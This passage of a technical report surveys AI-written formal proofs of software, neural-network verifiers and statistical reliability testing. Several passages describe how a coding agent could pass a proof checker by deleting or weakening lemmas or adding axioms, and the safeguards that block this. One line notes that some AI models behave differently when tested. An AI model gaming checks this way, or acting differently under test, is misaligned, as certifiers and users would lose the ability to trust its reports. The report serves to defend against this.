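The 77.6% figure overstates how much work the system could save, because a one-line proof counts the same as a long one. The system proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs ran to more than 10 lines. Across the whole test, the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the human-written proof lines. He and colleagues also estimate how much of the expert's effort the system would save if a person began each proof and the system finished it. Their estimate is 71.1% in the preprint and 79.8% in the peer-reviewed version. Both figures are averages over theorems, most of which have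 short proofs, so the share of proof lines seems a better guide to the work saved.

By May 2026, general-purpose models were doing well without special training. Yao tested them on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, in which a system receives a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks when it could call tools, read the prover's output and try again, up to a limit of 50 model calls.

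### A whole library without a failure

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) describes Aria, which runs Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, with the Claude Opus 4.7 model. The paper tests Aria on Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Researchers use Iris to prove properties of Rust, file systems and distributed systems, and a single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove.

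Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules but kept the statements, and Aria proved every lemma. It needed one attempt for 79.2% of them and never more than 29. The average lemma took a little over five minutes, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas that Kan and colleagues tried about Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

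The Aria agent reads the source files, chooses its own approach and writes a complete proof, whereas He and colleagues' system follows a fixed search. If Coq rejects the proof, a control program returns the line that failed, the error message and what remained to be proved. The agent then tries again, up to 30 times.

The control program also prevents the agent from passing Coq's check without proving the original lemmas. An agent that can edit the file could delete a difficult lemma, weaken it, or add an axiom that assumes the answer, and Coq would accept the result. Aria therefore blocks new axioms and unfinished proofs, and checks that every original lemma is still there and unchanged. Anyone who certifies AI-written proofs will need the same safeguards, because the kernel checks only the file it is given.

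The perfect score on Iris came after people had chosen the definitions, written the statements and split the argument into thousands of small lemmas, so it doesn't show that AI can now verify any program. How finely the argument is split matters. On three modules that exist in both Coq and Lean, Aria succeeded at the first attempt more often with the Lean version, where the lemmas are smaller. Anyone starting a proof of a new operating system would have to make all those choices first.

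In October, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) came closer to verifying new code in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. Their system, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model and lets an agent start other agents to work on parts of a proof. It proved or disproved 597 of 600 conditions in a benchmark drawn from industrial verification.

Because EasyProver had solved nearly all of the existing benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one. An AI agent wrote Rust programs for LeetCode programming puzzles, a conventional tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about the programs. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each.

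These proofs are harder partly because they concern real machine arithmetic. In Rust, unlike in mathematics, the sum of two whole numbers may not fit into the 32 bits set aside for it, so the proof has to show that this never happens. Some of the remaining 47.3% may also be impossible to prove, because the agent wrote some statements that it intended to be false.

The results so far differ as much in what the systems started with as in how well they did:

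| Work | What the system received | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| VeruSAGE | Proof tasks from existing Rust projects | Over 80% of 849 |
| Zhang and colleagues | seL4 theorems, with the lemmas from the human proofs | 51.67% of 660 |
| He and colleagues | seL4 theorems and access to the library | Up to 77.6% |
| Yao | Specifications, with the program still to write | 95.0% of 423 |
| Kan and colleagues | Iris lemmas, with the rest of the library | 100% of 4,257 |
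| Ganguly and colleagues | Translated programs and AI-written statements | 52.7% of 2,000 |

The seL4 studies relied on small models, while Aria used one of the strongest then available and let it correct itself many times, so the results don't show that Iris is easier than seL4. However, when He and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on one seL4 theorem with a three-step human proof, both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. A fair comparison would run an agent like Aria on all of seL4.

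### Had the models seen the proofs before?

The seL4 and Iris proofs have been public for years, so language models have probably seen at least some of them in training. As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues kept their test theorems out of their own training data. Kan and colleagues cut Aria off from the internet and the project's history, where it could have found the deleted proofs.

About 94% of AutoReal's proofs differed from the human ones, and Kan and colleagues say that all of Aria's did, except for trivial one-line proofs. Longer proofs resembled the originals less, according to He and colleagues. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model that had already seen the human proofs might still have reworded them.

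In a stronger test by Kan and colleagues, Aria proved all 72 lemmas in three files that nobody had yet translated from Coq into Lean. The model could not have memorized Lean proofs of these lemmas because none existed. But the corresponding Coq modules already had proofs, so the main ideas were available.

The LeetCode benchmark is the best evidence that models can prove things about unfamiliar code. Its puzzles are public, but the programs and statements are new. Models succeeded much less often on it than on Iris. This is consistent with memory having helped them on Iris, but the new tasks may just have been harder.

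For a certifier, a memorised proof is as good as an original one, because the kernel checks both. Memorisation matters to an organisation deciding whether to rely on these tools for private code. It should expect results closer to those on new programs, and should try the tools on its own code before committing to a schedule.

### What the proofs cost to produce

None of the studies reports the full cost of its proofs. Aria used about 380 hours of model time on Iris, but Kan and colleagues paid for a flat-rate subscription, so they report no cost per proof. EasyProver's hardest proofs needed more than 300 agents in a single run, which must have been expensive.

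He and colleagues come closest. When they replaced their own small model with commercial ones, the search cost about $4.10 per theorem. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 seL4 theorems in their dataset would cost about $120,000, far less than 20 years of a specialist's pay. But the best version with a commercial model proved only 52% of a sample of 200 theorems, and somebody would have to prove the rest, which would include most of the theorems with long proofs.

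Open models are another way to save money. Kan and colleagues gave 40 easy Iris lemmas to Kimi K2.6, an open model. It proved all of them but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7, and it often failed on lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines. For now, an organisation that can't send its code to an outside company may therefore have to accept fewer proofs.

Even so, writing a proof now takes so much less effort that effort may soon stop being the main reason software lacks one.

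### Can AI write the specification?

The study by Ma and colleagues is the most useful test of this, because it starts from bug reports written by people. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real problems in Python projects, each with hidden tests for judging a repair. Ma and colleagues had AI agents write a formal specification for each problem. These agents could see the correct repair and the hidden tests. Other programs and AI auditors then looked for faults in the specifications.

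With these reference specifications in hand, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair the bugs, with different amounts of help:

| What the model had | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% |
| The bug report, a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The bug report and the location of the fault | 88.2% |
| The bug report, a verifier and the reference specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

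(The ranges cover three verification tools.)

A correct specification improved the model's results by about 10 percentage points. Roughly 3 of those points may have come from showing the model where to look, since the location alone improved results by that much. When the model wrote its own specification, its results did not improve, even though it could usually prove that its program met the specification.

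Ma and colleagues then asked the model for specifications alone and had AI auditors check them. Only 56% passed. The usual fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that a specification described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. If a bug affects two functions and the specification covers only one, the model can prove that its repair meets the specification and still leave the bug in the other function.

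A proof would not have caught the error in the hospital monitor that counts three failed readings in total instead of three in a row, because the model would have put the same mistake into the specification. A proof also makes such a mistake harder to notice, because people tend to trust a program labeled "verified".

AI auditors could help to find these faults, but the ones in this study aren't accurate enough to decide on their own. They rejected 92% of the specifications that went with failed repairs, but also 51% of those that went with successful ones, so a release pipeline that relied on them would block about half of the successful repairs. Some of those rejections may be correct, since a program can pass its tests with an incomplete specification, but a person would have to check.

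The study also gives a reason to keep trying. Working without help, Opus 4.8 produced 425 repairs that passed every hidden test. For 134 of these, or about 32%, AI auditors then wrote new tests that the official repair passed and the model's repair failed. (Ma and colleagues call this 26.8% of the passing repairs, but that is the share of all 500 problems.) A few of these differences may concern behaviour that the bug report didn't specify, but many of the repairs were probably wrong in ways that the hidden tests missed and a good specification might have caught.

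In the same study, a structured English specification raised the share of repairs that passed the hidden tests to 97.8%, higher than any formal specification did, but only 80.0% also survived the auditors' search for differences. With formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% of repairs passed the tests and the verifier, and had a program that the AI judges thought matched the repair. The two checks differ, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that an English specification helps a model write the program and gives a weaker check on the result.

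For now, it makes sense for a model to draft the specification and for a person who understands the job to approve it. Reviewers can make this easier by asking for examples. They would spot the misunderstanding about the monitor much faster in "Alert after failures at 9:00, 9:05 and 9:20, with good readings in between" than in a line of logic.

### What lies underneath a proof

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. If one of those assumptions is false, the kernel can misbehave even if the proof contains no mistake.

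In 2026, testers found a buffer overflow in software that a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, relies on. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers often exploit such errors. The developers had written this version of zlib and its proof in Lean, but the proof didn't cover Lean's runtime, the supporting software that provides memory while a Lean program runs. The overflow was in that runtime.

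The proof still had value, because its claims about the compression code held and the runtime can be repaired once for every program that uses it. But a certificate labeled only "formally verified" would have misled its readers. The certificate should list the trusted base, and the team should fuzz the parts that the proof leaves out. Fuzzing complements proof because a fuzzer runs the whole program, including parts that nobody thought to list.

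Some assumptions are inside the proof itself. Verus lets a programmer write "assume" before a claim, and the tool accepts the claim without proof. This is useful in a draft, but a single false assumption can make every later result meaningless. Antoneac and colleagues asked Claude to verify a doubly linked list, a chain in which each item points to the one before and the one after. Over several rounds, they and the model reduced the assumptions from 75 to 11. Verus then reported no errors, but the remaining 11 covered the connection between the chain in memory and the list it is supposed to represent, which is most of what a user would want to know.

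Certifiers can check for this easily, since a program can count the assumptions in a file. Ganguly and colleagues automate a similar check for Lean. Their system accepts a finished proof only if it has no gaps and depends on no axioms outside an approved list.

Translation can also introduce errors that a proof doesn't catch. The proofs in SWE-Proof don't apply directly to the Python code that the projects run. Two of its three tools require the repair to be translated into another language, and all three replace the unchanged functions around it with axioms. The researchers tested these axioms on many inputs and had AI auditors compare the translation with the original. Ganguly and colleagues ran each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs and kept only the pairs whose outputs matched. These precautions are sensible, but they are tests, so the proofs support conclusions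 about the real program only to the extent that the tests are reliable.

### What happens when the code changes

After a change, the computer can rerun all the old proofs, and those that still pass need no further work. The number that fail depends less on how many lines changed than on how many proofs relied on what changed.

If a programmer replaces the routine for finding the largest number in a list with a faster one, only that routine needs a new proof. The proofs for the rest of the program still hold because they rely only on the routine's specification. If the programmer also makes the routine return zero for an empty list, the specification changes, and the proofs for all the code that uses the routine may need revision.

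| What changed | What needs a new proof or check |
|---|---|
| The code of one function | That function |
| A function's specification | That function and whatever relies on it |
| An invariant of the whole system | Every function that has to preserve it |
| The compiler, runtime or hardware | The assumptions about it, since the old proofs will still pass |

The last row is easy to miss. When a team updates its compiler, the prover reports no problem because the proofs don't cover the compiler, so a person has to notice that an assumption has changed.

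Changes to invariants can require a lot of verification work. The seL4 developers reported in 2009 that re-verifying the system after adding one feature took about a person-year. The feature affected less than 5% of the code but cut across the whole design. Small local changes took much less work. Developers who plan frequent updates to a proved system should divide it into parts with stable specifications and keep the features that change most out of the proved core.

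AI could do much of the repair. If an update broke 100 lemmas and each took as long as the average Iris lemma, Aria would need about 9 hours to prove them one after another. Running several agents at once would be faster, though the slowest proof could still take hours. Proof times are less predictable for the system built by He and colleagues. It finished 58.4% of the theorems within 10 minutes and 80.8% within 2 hours, but a few very slow proofs raised the average time for a successful proof to 139 minutes.

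Proof repair is slower than rerunning a typical set of tests, which may take minutes. A day of repair would hardly matter to a team that releases every two months, but it would matter to one that releases several times a day, unless most of that team's changes leave the proved parts alone.

These estimates are probably optimistic, because none of the experiments repaired proofs after a real change. Kan and colleagues, for example, deleted a proof but left the program and the lemma as they were, so a proof was certain to exist. After a real change, some of the old lemmas may be false, and a system that looks only for proofs could use its whole budget trying to prove one of them. EasyProver also tries to prove the opposite, and Isabelle's counterexample tools can sometimes expose a false claim in seconds.

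When a code change makes a lemma false, the new code may have a bug, or the lemma may describe behaviour that the team meant to change. An agent told to make all the proofs pass could weaken the lemma because that is easier than fixing the code. This is harmless if the lemma is only a step in the argument, because the kernel will check that the main theorem still follows. But weakening the main theorem lowers the standard that the software must meet.

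A release pipeline can separate these cases by letting agents rewrite proofs and intermediate lemmas freely, but requiring human review whenever the specification, the list of assumptions or the trusted base changes. An update that only makes the code faster could then be released without anyone having to read a new specification. The Pentagon's rule on critical functions would still require a person to approve AI-written changes to them.

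## Formal verification of neural networks

A proof about ordinary code can follow the code's structure, function by function, but a neural network has only layers of weights, so a verifier analyses the trained network as a whole. Engineers specify a set of inputs and a property of the output, then use the verifier to try to prove that every input in the set produces an output with that property. If some input does not, a good verifier returns it as a counterexample.

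### A network with two hidden neurons

This small network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(a − b)

h2 = ReLU(b − a)

y = h1 + h2

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of each value from the ranges before it:

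1. a − b lies between −1 and 1, and so does b − a.
2. Therefore h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 on y is correct but too weak to prove the property. For y to reach 2, a − b and b − a would both have to equal 1, which is impossible. Interval analysis doesn't rule this out because it bounds h1 and h2 independently.

Branch and bound divides the inputs into cases and computes bounds for each. If a is at least b, then h2 is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, then h1 is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

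The leading tools use linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs. When x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. So h1 is at most (a − b + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (b − a + 1)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, a and b cancel, leaving y ≤ 1 without any split.

Linear bounds can still be too loose to prove a true property. In this network, y is never more than a + b, but the linear bounds allow y to be as high as 1 when a and b are both 0. The tool then has to split the problem into the same two cases as before, and each is easy to prove.

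### Exact solving and its cost

An exact solver looks for an input that breaks the property, here one that makes y greater than 1.5. Showing that no such input exists proves the property. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from the ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, which standard software handles easily. Each ReLU adds a choice, because it is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero).

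SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, explore these choices directly. Integer-programming solvers represent each choice by a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For h = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, the conditions are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ z, h ≤ x + 1 − z

If z is 1, they force h to equal x. If z is 0, they force h to be 0.

Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive, and n neurons have 2ⁿ. Bounds on the neurons' inputs can reduce the number of cases, because only neurons whose input could be either positive or negative need a split. One split can also settle several neurons, as the sign of a − b does for both h1 and h2.

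| Method | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search for counterexamples | A counterexample is conclusive, but finding none proves nothing | Low |
| Interval bounds | A proof is valid, but many true properties stay unproved | About as much as running the network twice |
| Linear bounds | The same, with fewer properties left unproved | Higher, but still manageable for large networks |
| Exact solving | A proof or a counterexample, given enough time | Up to 2ⁿ cases |
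| Branch and bound | The same, if it continues until every case is settled | Up to 2ⁿ cases, often far fewer |

(The guarantees assume exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs.)

Katz, Barrett and colleagues state in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but no known method always finds one quickly when it exists. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades.

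This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let the inputs A, B and C be 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(1 − A − B − C) outputs 1 if all three are false, which violates the condition "A or B or C", and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron for each condition in the puzzle, and use other neurons to reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the total can be zero, so answering one question answers the other.

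NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many networks are much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved them all. The practical difficulty for a certifier is that nobody can promise how long the verifier will take on the next version of a network.

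### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Verification of neural networks became practical for a real safety problem in 2017. The application was ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice comes from a table of several gigabytes, which is too large for typical aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, including the speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn.

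With 300 neurons, an exact solver could face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by extending simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Their solver, Reluplex, works like this:

1. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after.
2. It starts with trial values, which may break some of the rules that connect the variables.
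3. It repairs the broken rules one at a time.
4. If the repairs don't settle a particular ReLU, it tries the active and inactive cases separately.
5. It stops when every rule holds, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which gives a proof.

Many of the ReLUs never had to be split into cases. Among other properties, Katz and colleagues proved that the collision-avoidance system always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when the aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of only 10 to 20 neurons.

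The original run times in 2017 ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The French tool PyRAT took between one and three seconds on each of 45 of the proofs. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from graphics processors rather than from better algorithms.

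### What verifiers could do in 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 16 benchmarks in the main track, and the 2026 edition had 24. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

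| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in stated situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates respond sensibly to sensor changes | About 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | About 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
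| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Networks trained to be provable | Not stated | Same label after small pixel changes | About 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

The 94% figure slightly overstates the winner's performance, because nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark with networks of only about 4,000 parameters. Without that benchmark, the figure is 91%. However, several benchmarks leave out problems that a simple method can solve, so they are harder than a random sample would be.

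The winning tool had no difficulty with the largest network, which had 138 million parameters, but failed in more than a third of cases on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of parameters, and the number of undecided neurons depends on how wide a set of inputs the property covers. Transformers also multiply values together, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. On the traffic-sign networks, which round most weights to plus or minus one, all 36 of the winning tool's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

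Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 92%. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. This is encouraging for the use of AI to speed up certification, but a certifier would want stronger evidence than one competition before trusting an AI-written verifier.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A certifier can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that none exists is much harder, because most verifiers output only a verdict. They have no small proof-checking kernel like Lean's, so users must trust the whole program.

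The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. The published penalty totals combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, so a high total does not necessarily mean many false proofs. Agate, a new tool, received the most penalties, 955, and its developer blames much of its poor showing on a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner received one penalty, on a benchmark where the designers had hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

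These totals probably undercount false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, received only two penalties, even though it infers some of its "proofs" from sampled outputs and its developer calls them unsound.

In a competition between verification tools, one called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties, while the winner proved only 123. ACT finished tenth overall and gave wrong answers on other problems. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose tools that wrongly report a property as proved. The results therefore don't show whether ACT has a better method or a bug.

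Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a certifier could run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

### How these networks compare with products

The networks for small controllers and predictors are close to what a company might field. Collins Aerospace supplied the aircraft-parts benchmark as a realistic example for future avionics, and seven tools solved all of it.

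The perception benchmarks use reduced versions of networks. To include YOLOv2, which finds objects in images, the designers replaced its main part with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner solved 66 of the 72 problems on this version. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of their test images correctly, which is too inaccurate for use in a car. General-purpose language models are vastly larger, and these results provide no evidence that a verifier could handle one.

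Benchmarks that involve language can look more impressive than they are. One benchmark covers chatbots that must admit to being machines and medical chatbots that must not give harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier analyses only the classifier. The winning verifier solved all 1,080 problems, but 662 of its answers were counterexamples, and some of these may be lists of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

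*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) says that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGGNet-16 result shows that this claim is too pessimistic for properties about small changes to one image. The claim is more reasonable for the harder task of calculating the exact share of inputs that violate a property. One exact method took hours on networks the size of ACAS Xu and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Sampling gave a close estimate in under 16 minutes, but with a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

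### Properties that nobody can write down

The usual property for an image classifier is local robustness. For an image x and a limit e, it requires that:

for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than e, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

This is precise enough for a verifier to check. Nobody can write down "the network recognises every pedestrian" as precisely, because a pedestrian, like a runway sign, is hard to define in pixels.

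Local robustness is a poor substitute for correct behavior in the field. In the transformer benchmark, e, the most that any pixel may change, is 1/255, or one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A pedestrian who takes one step forward changes many pixels by far more than this. Each proof also applies only to images close to one original, so 10,000 proofs about 10,000 photographs do not cover a street that looks different from all of them.

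Even this modest property is hard to achieve. One of the competition's networks, trained specifically to be verifiable, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the label stays correct when any pixel values change by up to 2/255. Another network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label withstands changes of that size for only 35.5%.

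Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One benchmark covers all the images that a camera in a room would see if it moved or turned slightly, but the movement is only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Other researchers put a second network, which generates images, in front of the network under test. The verifier then has to consider only a few inputs to the generator, such as the distance to a car and some numbers that control the surroundings.

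A generator lets engineers write a property about cars and distances. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover cars in fog if the generator can't produce images of them. The generator therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is more than this many feet away" as a limit on one input. Neural-network proofs are therefore much more useful for components that receive measurements than for those that receive raw images or text.

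### Checking every point on a grid

Engineers sometimes have a complete specification because the network replaces a table that already contains the right answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used such a specification for collision avoidance. They tested two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

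To build a Safety Net, developers train networks on the original table and then run them at every point in it. A second, smaller table stores the correct advice for each point that a network gets wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the smaller table. It uses the stored advice if the point is there and the network's advice otherwise.

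| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and small table together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The result agrees with the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the networks are. A worse network only makes the second table larger. The method suits frequent retraining because the same check works on any new version. Running all 36 million points of the larger system one by one would take about half an hour at the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor.

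The "100% correct" guarantee holds only at the grid points, and the system handles everything in between by rounding. An earlier version of the idea divided a more restricted problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verifiers, including Reluplex, to try to prove agreement throughout each box. It used the table for boxes where they couldn't. This gives a stronger guarantee but takes much more work.

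The claimed saving in memory is also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with a table of at least 4 GiB for the real one. But the simplified systems only need to store the best advice at each grid point. At one byte per point, a plain table would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets as built. (They estimate that tighter storage would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB.)

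Compression would matter more for the real system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion points, which would take more than a gigabyte even at one byte per point, while a current flight computer may have only 512 MB of memory. They say that their results demonstrate a method and don't predict the size of a certified product.

### When the computer rounds its numbers

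Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store that many digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries may add them in different orders.

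The errors are usually tiny, but they matter when an output lies close to the limit. In a 2026 cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, the winner reported proofs of 34, while two other tools reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The organisers penalised neither side.

The likely reason is a new rounding rule. A counterexample must now meet the input conditions exactly, but its output may miss the required value by up to 0.0001. Such a near miss still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. The rule is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but a certifier needs to know what the fielded system will do.

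Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stronger property than necessary. If a classifier's top score always leads by at least 0.001, rounding errors that change the lead by less than that can't alter the label. They then need to know the maximum rounding error on the actual hardware. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The grid check in a Safety Net captures the effects of rounding because it runs the real network. But it should be repeated on the aircraft's own computer, since a workstation may round differently.

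### Reusing a proof after an update

An old proof doesn't apply to new weights, so the simplest response to retraining is to run the verifier again. This is fast enough for small networks. Even if all 186 ACAS Xu problems ran to their 116-second limit, they would take six hours on one machine. Reusing work from the old proof is more valuable for larger networks and harder properties.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the output of the two-neuron network to y = h1 + 1.2 × h2. The team still wants to prove that y is at most 1.5, and could reuse its earlier work in several ways:

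- **Keep the cases.** The split on the sign of a − b still works. The verifier recalculates the bounds and gets 1 in one case and 1.2 in the other. It saves the time it would have spent looking for a good split, which can be much of the work in a hard proof.
- **Prove a range of weights in advance.** If the weights on h1 and h2 may be anything from 0 to 1.5, y still can't exceed 1.5. Any update that changes only these weights, and stays within the range, then needs no new proof. The verifier NNV can already analyse changes to a network's weights.
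- **Bound the difference.** The new output exceeds the old one by 0.2 × h2, which is at most 0.2. Since the old output was at most 1, the new one is at most 1.2. The competition's new specification format allows a property to mention several networks, so engineers can write such comparisons directly.

The same methods can help verify compressed networks. Rounding each weight to fewer digits changes it by at most a known amount, so a proof for a range of weights may cover the compressed version. Researchers have also used formal analysis to check that compressing the ACAS Xu tables into networks preserves the structure of the tables' advice.

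An old proof can't be reused if the update makes the property false. For example, with a weight of 1.6 on h2, the inputs a = 0 and b = 1 give y = 1.6, which violates the property. Reuse can also fail when the property is still true. Allowing many weights to vary at once loosens the bounds until they no longer prove anything useful. Retraining can change which neurons are undecided, so that the old cases don't help, and compression may remove a neuron the old proof depended on. The old proof may not apply at all to a new architecture.

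Developers can limit retraining so that the weights stay within the range the proof covers, but this also limits what the network can learn. That may be acceptable for a small correction to a controller. A vendor that replaces its model every two months will have to start the proof again each time.

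## Statistical testing and operating experience

In statistical testing, engineers run a system many times under realistic conditions, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in use. They only need to recognise a failure, such as a car not stopping for a pedestrian. Proving that a network will always recognise pedestrians would require a more precise description of a pedestrian than anyone can write. Statistical testing works for any kind of software, including very large neural networks, and testers don't need to see the weights. The difficulty is that the system may change before they have done enough testing.

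### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. At 95% confidence, it therefore takes about 300 failure-free trials to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

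Here 95% confidence means that a system with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean the system is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

If the system fails once during the test, the testers need about 4.7/p trials in total, and if it fails twice they need about 6.3/p. These figures assume that nobody repairs the fault, because a repair creates a new version and the count starts again.

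The trials must also resemble real use. A fuzzer deliberately produces strange inputs, so a clean fuzzing run doesn't give a failure rate. Some AI models also behave differently when tested.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A thousand drives down the same street on one afternoon provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for correlation between tests and found that a long run without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. This can happen because testers would also see a perfect record if they kept repeating one easy case.

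### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities commonly require that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that makes this requirement look reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours.

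In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. One copy on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

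Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, then:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

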